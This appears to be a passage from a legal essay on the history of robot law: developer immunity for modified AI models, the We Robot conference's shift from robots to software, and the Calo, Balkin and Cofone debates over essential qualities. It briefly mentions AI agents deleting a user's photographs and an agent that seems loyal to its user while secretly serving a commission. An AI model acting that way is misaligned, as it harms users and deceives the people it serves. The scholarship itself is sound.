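The wording of his immunity would also cause trouble. It protects the manufacturer whenever the injury results from the use the owner chose, "no matter how tame or mundane". The user of an AI agent always chooses the task, so the immunity could cover nearly everything. If she asks an unmodified model to tidy her disk and it deletes her photographs, the developer could claim immunity because she chose that use. A workable version would protect developers only from liability for harm caused by other people's changes.

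Courts could often identify those effects. An expert could run the original model and the altered one on the same task 1,000 times each. If the original deletes the photographs twice and the altered one deletes them 300 times, the alteration very probably caused the deletion. If both delete them about 300 times, the flaw came from the developer. The test requires a copy of the altered model, which a criminal will not have kept, though a careful company will.

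The EU's AI Act already spares open-source developers some paperwork, unless their model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the person who does it usually won't take on those duties.

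Immunity is therefore easiest to justify when a developer tested a model with modest capabilities before publishing it, including how easily a user could remove its safeguards, and a user then caused the harm by altering it. Immunity is much harder to justify for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because the developer can prevent the harm only before release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers responsible for what "their models" do to third parties, so its drafters will have to decide whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else has retrained it.

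## Why did the field study machines with bodies, and was its method sound?

Most robot law scholars studied machines with bodies because, around 2012, those were the machines that armies used, legislatures regulated and technology companies bought. Few pictured anything like a downloadable language model, which is a file of numbers.

### The robots of 2012

Military drones raised the most urgent questions. In September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom no court had tried. The following February, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to open American airspace to civilian drones by 2015. Four papers at the first We Robot conference dealt with military machines. Its brochure included the question "When is killing by a robot a war crime?", according to Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising*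 (2012).

Driverless cars had improved quickly, partly through contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry drove just over seven. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google hired some of the engineers and was soon testing cars on public roads. Nevada passed a driverless car law in 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012. That year DARPA announced a contest for robots that could work in disaster areas.

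In March 2012 Amazon agreed to pay $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves around warehouses. Google bought eight robotics companies in 2013, including Boston Dynamics, known for its walking machines. A month after buying Boston Dynamics, it bought DeepMind, a London maker of learning software. Google's parent company later sold Boston Dynamics and kept DeepMind, which now develops the Gemini models. But in 2014 a lawyer could reasonably have thought the walking machines were more likely than the learning software to cause legal trouble.

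Robot law's focus on machines with bodies was partly a division of labor, because other scholars were already studying software that made decisions about people. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), for example, the law professor Danielle Citron described government computer systems that wrongly cut people off from welfare benefits.

That division had a drawback, which an example in Miami New Times illustrates. A police robot mistakes an innocent teenager for a fugitive and shoots at him as he runs away. The robot fires, but the mistake comes from its facial recognition software. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after such software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. Human officers handcuffed him, so the software's error led to his detention without a robot.

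### The robot in fiction

The name We Robot plays on Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, and critics of robot law argue that science fiction also shaped the field's arguments. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers wiping out humanity. Asimov disliked such stories and gave his robots built-in laws to keep people safe. But both writers imagined robots as individual bodies, clearly separate from humans, and both cared mainly about the human future.

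On this view, lawyers who wrote about robots made the same assumptions. They tended to define robots as physical objects and to use cars and drones as examples. Some discussed constitutional rights for robots, or marriage to them, and pictured a humanoid machine even where the argument did not require one. Films about AI without a body often treat it as a physical object too. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, one AI controls machines across a city, yet the heroes defeat it by destroying its physical core.

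The critics' main complaint is that real systems are only partly in one place. A driverless car exchanges data with distant computers, which may change how it drives. A food courier is part of a system that also includes her bicycle, her phone and the delivery platform. Suppose the platform's software sets a delivery time that she can meet only by running red lights, and she hits a pedestrian. A lawyer looking for a robot would not find one, even though the software helped cause the accident.

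This account explains the field's imagery better than its choice of subject. Apart from Asimov's influence, the economic loss rule gave lawyers a reason to concentrate on injuries, and so on machines that can injure. The critics also acknowledge that some lawyers in the field included software from the start. Their alternative, to think in terms of hybrids of humans and machines, still leaves a judge to decide who the defendant is. In the courier's case, the judge would have to choose between the rider and the platform.

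Balkin had given a milder warning in 2015, when he told lawyers not to "confuse the vividness of our imagination with certainty". He wrote that they thought they already knew what the law of robotics would be about, partly because they had grown up with stories about artificial beings. He traced such stories back to Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, whose statues were so lifelike that people chained them up to stop them running away.

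### How We Robot turned to software

The University of Miami School of Law issued the first call for papers in 2011, asking for work on "legal and policy issues relating to robotics". In its call for the April 2026 meeting in Berlin, We Robot (2025) still described a conference on robotics but invited papers on "robotics and artificial intelligence".

The papers changed more than the calls did. Leaving out posters, demonstrations and panels without listed papers, five of the programmes divide as follows:

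| Year | Papers | Robots and other physical machines | Software, or AI in general | Either or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 2014 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2016 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The share of papers about physical machines fell from 85% in 2012 to a third in 2026. These figures are based on a small number of papers, classified mostly by title, and titles can mislead. One of the "robot" papers on We Robot's 2012 programme, by Jason Millar and Ian Kerr, discussed IBM's Watson, a program that had won a television quiz. "When Robot Eyes Are Watching You", a 2014 We Robot paper, was about the automated scanning of people's communications. Some authors evidently called software a robot because the conference was about robots.

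The field began to turn toward software between 2016 and 2019. The only paper clearly about software at We Robot (2016) was on whether the First Amendment protects what AI produces. We Robot's *Program* (2019) included papers on algorithmic risk assessment and on how government agencies should manage AI. By We Robot (2026), the subjects included language models in legal interpretation, bonds to cover AI risks, and Paternolli and Calo's argument about negligence and AI agents. The shift therefore began several years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the field was following developments in software more than predicting them.

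Slow progress in robotics probably encouraged the move. Grossman's net.wars column *Catoptromancy* describes a workshop at the 2025 meeting in which six people played a robot, one as its brain and five as its sensors, and had trouble finding a purple shirt. AJung Moon, an engineer who helped run the exercise, described a student's robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres because its sensor was too slow. Grossman concluded that the lawyers were moving ahead while the technology underlying robots lagged. Participants at the same workshop considered a driverless car that kills a cyclist and an automated visa system that turns away a refugee, a pairing that would have looked odd at the first meeting.

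The field's second book shows the same change, with a delay. Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen (2025) collected eleven chapters in *Robot Law: Volume II*, mostly by people who had contributed to the conference, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law*. Four chapters are clearly about software: the algorithms of online platforms, medical machine learning, AI authorship, and free speech for AI. The first volume of *Robot Law* had much less about software. Its clearest example was an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote code to issue speeding tickets. Using the same driving data, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

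Martin Holohan Jr (2025), who reviewed the second volume for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, wrote that the first volume dealt with foundational questions and the second with systems that are already part of society and can act, in some respects, without an obvious human decision. The second description fits AI agents well, but no chapter title mentions agents or language models. Several chapters, including those by Hartzog, Elish, and Birhane and van Dijk, began as papers written between 2015 and 2020, so the 2025 book records what the field thought before language models became widely used.

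### The law of the horse

Specialists in robot law switched easily from drones to language models, so one might ask whether robot law was ever a distinct subject. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, raised the same doubt about Internet law at a conference in 1996. He pointed out that many cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them, get kicked by them and sue their vets, but a course on "the law of the horse" would only collect scattered cases. He thought students would learn more by studying contracts and torts and then applying them to horses, and that the same was true of computers.

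Lawrence Lessig, a leading scholar of cyberlaw, answered in 1999 that studying the Internet, unlike studying horses, teaches lawyers something general about how law and technical design compete and combine. He argued that software controls what people can do online, often more effectively than a statute does.

Calo (2015) instead proposed a test for deciding when a technology deserves its own field. A lawyer first identifies the technology's "essential qualities", the features that distinguish it from what came before. She then looks for legal rules that depend on the absence of those features. Calo called a technology "exceptional" if it disturbs such rules in many areas at once, so that restoring the old balance of interests would take systematic changes to the law. Horses fail this test because ordinary sales and injury law can deal with them. Calo thought the Internet had passed it and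 that robots would too.

Calo used this method, with embodiment as the essential quality, to predict that software makers' protection from liability would break down. The prediction follows if embodiment is the right quality to pick, but it is hard to know in advance which qualities will matter.

### Essential qualities or social use

Balkin thought nobody could know this in advance. He wrote that thirty years earlier, people might have said the essential quality of a mobile phone was that its owner could make calls away from home. By 2015 people used their phones mostly for other things, and the word "phone" was out of date.

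The Internet had changed just as much. In 1991 people used it mainly to send email and exchange files, and an observer might have picked out anonymity and the ease of crossing borders as its essential features. By 1999 it was clear that governments could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought. Some years later, its most striking feature was how easily strangers could use it to organise and work together. Balkin thought Calo's list of the Internet's qualities looked convincing because Calo had drawn it up after two decades of experience with the Internet, which nobody had with robots.

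Balkin instead asked what a technology makes newly important in how people deal with one another. A new machine arrives in a society that already has laws and expectations about who bears which risks, a setting he called the "scene of regulation". People then compete over how to use the machine, and the legal problems come from that competition as much as from the hardware.

The recent history of language models supports his view. In 2022 most people used one by typing questions into a chat window, so lawyers worried about false statements, copyright and cheating in exams. Three years later, companies were connecting the same kind of model to browsers and payment cards, and the disputes were about unauthorised purchases and access to websites. A lawyer who said in 2022 that the essential quality of a language model was producing text would have been right about the technology but failed to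 anticipate most of the law of agents.

Balkin's approach also has a weakness, because lawyers can learn little from it until people start using the machine. The founders of We Robot wanted to reach engineers before the designs were fixed, so they had to guess which features would cause trouble. Balkin guessed too when he named emergence and substitution as the main problems, but unlike Calo, he treated his list as provisional. Calo's method is also useful if lawyers check its list whenever people find a new use for the technology.

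### Cofone's test of the three qualities

Cofone made such a check in *Servers and Waiters* (2018), three years after Balkin's reply. The title comes from a European commissioner who told him that most of her colleagues could not tell a server from a waiter. Cofone wanted to classify robots and AI agents without forcing lawmakers to call each one either a tool or a person. He kept Calo's three qualities but treated them as matters of degree, then compared machines with things the law already covers.

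In his table, a tool has very little emergence or social valence. A wild animal has a lot of emergence but little social valence. A child has high emergence and very high social valence, and an adult scores very high on both. A lawyer can place a new machine on these scales, then start from the legal rules for whatever it most resembles and adjust them.

Cofone concluded that a body may let a robot fly or bake, but does not determine anyone's rights and duties. Like Balkin, he traced the apparent importance of embodiment to the American distinction between physical and financial harm, which most civil law countries do not draw. He compared this to a tax on metal. If Congress passed one, a robot's metal would affect its owner's taxes, but nobody would consider it essential to understanding robots.

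On these scales, an AI agent's nearest match depends on how it is used. An agent that chats warmly with a customer while booking her hotel has high emergence and high social valence, so its nearest match is a child. If the company uses the same model to sort invoices overnight, where nobody talks to it, its social valence drops and its nearest match becomes a wild animal. The keeper of a wild animal is usually liable without fault, while parents are generally liable only for their own carelessness. The company would therefore face stricter liability for the invoice agent than for the booking agent, even if both made equally serious mistakes.

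Cofone could avoid this result because he said the right comparison depends on the legal question. In an accident case, a court should look mainly at how unpredictable the machine is, while in a deception case it should look at how people respond to the machine. He was already worried in 2018 about a machine that seems loyal to its user while serving somebody else's commercial interests, as the hotel agent with the hidden commission does. But once a court has identified the legal question, comparing the machine to animals and children adds little. The judge and scholar Richard Posner, whom Cofone cites, had complained that analogies distract lawyers from the policy reasons that should decide a case.

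Two of Calo's three qualities thus apply to software as well as to robots, though only as matters of degree. The third does not apply to software, and it was the one most closely tied to the machines of 2012 and to American tort law, roughly as one would expect from Balkin's criticism.

### What judges thought a robot was

To test his ideas, Calo collected more than 200 American cases from over half a century that involved robots or similar machines, and examined nine in detail. According to We Robot's *Ryan Calo on ‘Robots In American Law’*, he wanted to test claims about the challenges robots pose and show that the law already had decades of experience with them.

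Some of the results supported Easterbrook. Calo acknowledged in a piece for Stanford CIS that the robot was incidental in many cases. In *Nannuzzi v. King* (1987), a robotic lawnmower injured a cameraman on the set of a Stephen King film. The legal issue would have been much the same if a stage light had fallen on him.

In other cases the robot did matter. The steamship *Central America* sank in the Atlantic in 1857, in water about a mile and a half deep. A salvage team that takes possession of a wreck can exclude its rivals, but teams traditionally took possession by sending down divers, who could not go that deep. The team sent an underwater robot instead. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) explains that the court accepted this as "telepossession", which required the team to find the wreck, transmit live images of it, place a robot nearby that could handle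 objects, and intend to control the site. Other courts have since cited the test. The robot's body had legal consequences unrelated to injury, since a camera alone would not have met the test.

Calo also collected cases that involved no robot, where the judge used the word as a figure of speech. Judges wrote that a court must not apply the law robotically, and that a witness who testifies like a robot deserves less trust. By "robot" they meant a machine that looks or acts like a person but only follows orders. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) concludes that judges had "poor, increasingly outdated views about robots". In a talk at the Strauss Center, Calo contrasted their picture with newer submarines that explore the ocean floor without step-by-step directions.

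Calo did not show that this picture changed the outcome of any case, and he accepted that a judge who used "robot" to mean a machine without discretion might still decide a dispute about an actual robot differently. The survey was also a poor test of emergence, because most of the machines in the older cases did what their operators told them, so the judges' picture was largely accurate. Still, the idea of a machine without discretion has lasted. The *Restatement*'s description of programs as instruments of their users depends on something like it, and so does the argument that an agent's purchase is the user's own.

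### Anticipation and hindsight

Anyone who searches a large literature with hindsight will find passages that seem to describe the present. Calo invented his room with a line of credit to test a definition. He did not say that anyone would build one, although it now looks like a forecast of shopping agents. A writer deserves credit for anticipating something only if the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, came before the evidence, and differed from what others expected.

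Elish's moral crumple zone meets this standard well. In April 2016 she said that the nearest human operator would take the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had instead argued in 2004 that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody could fairly be blamed. Richards and Smart worried that people would blame the machine, and Calo cited experiments in which people did so. After the Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

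Engineers and sociologists had studied the plight of human operators for decades before Elish. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automating a job leaves the human with the parts the designer could not automate, and with less practice at doing them. Elish added that operators would be blamed when these systems failed, and she expected the same with newer, more autonomous systems. Companies do not always blame a human, and Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot. But Amazon's "user error, not AI error" is very close to what she predicted, and it concerned an agent with no body.

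The field's early statements about emergence are a weaker example. In December 2011, an announcement of the first We Robot said that robots would learn and show "emergent behavior not necessarily contemplated by their designers" (Boing Boing, 2011). This was ten months before the breakthrough of deep learning, but the claim was so general that almost any surprise would confirm it, from a vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa to Claude's false tip about a murder. Alan Turing had already written in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, and Karnow had designed an insurance scheme around unpredictable software in 1996. Most computer scientists would have agreed with the announcement in 2011, so its accuracy is little evidence that robot lawyers had more foresight than anyone else.
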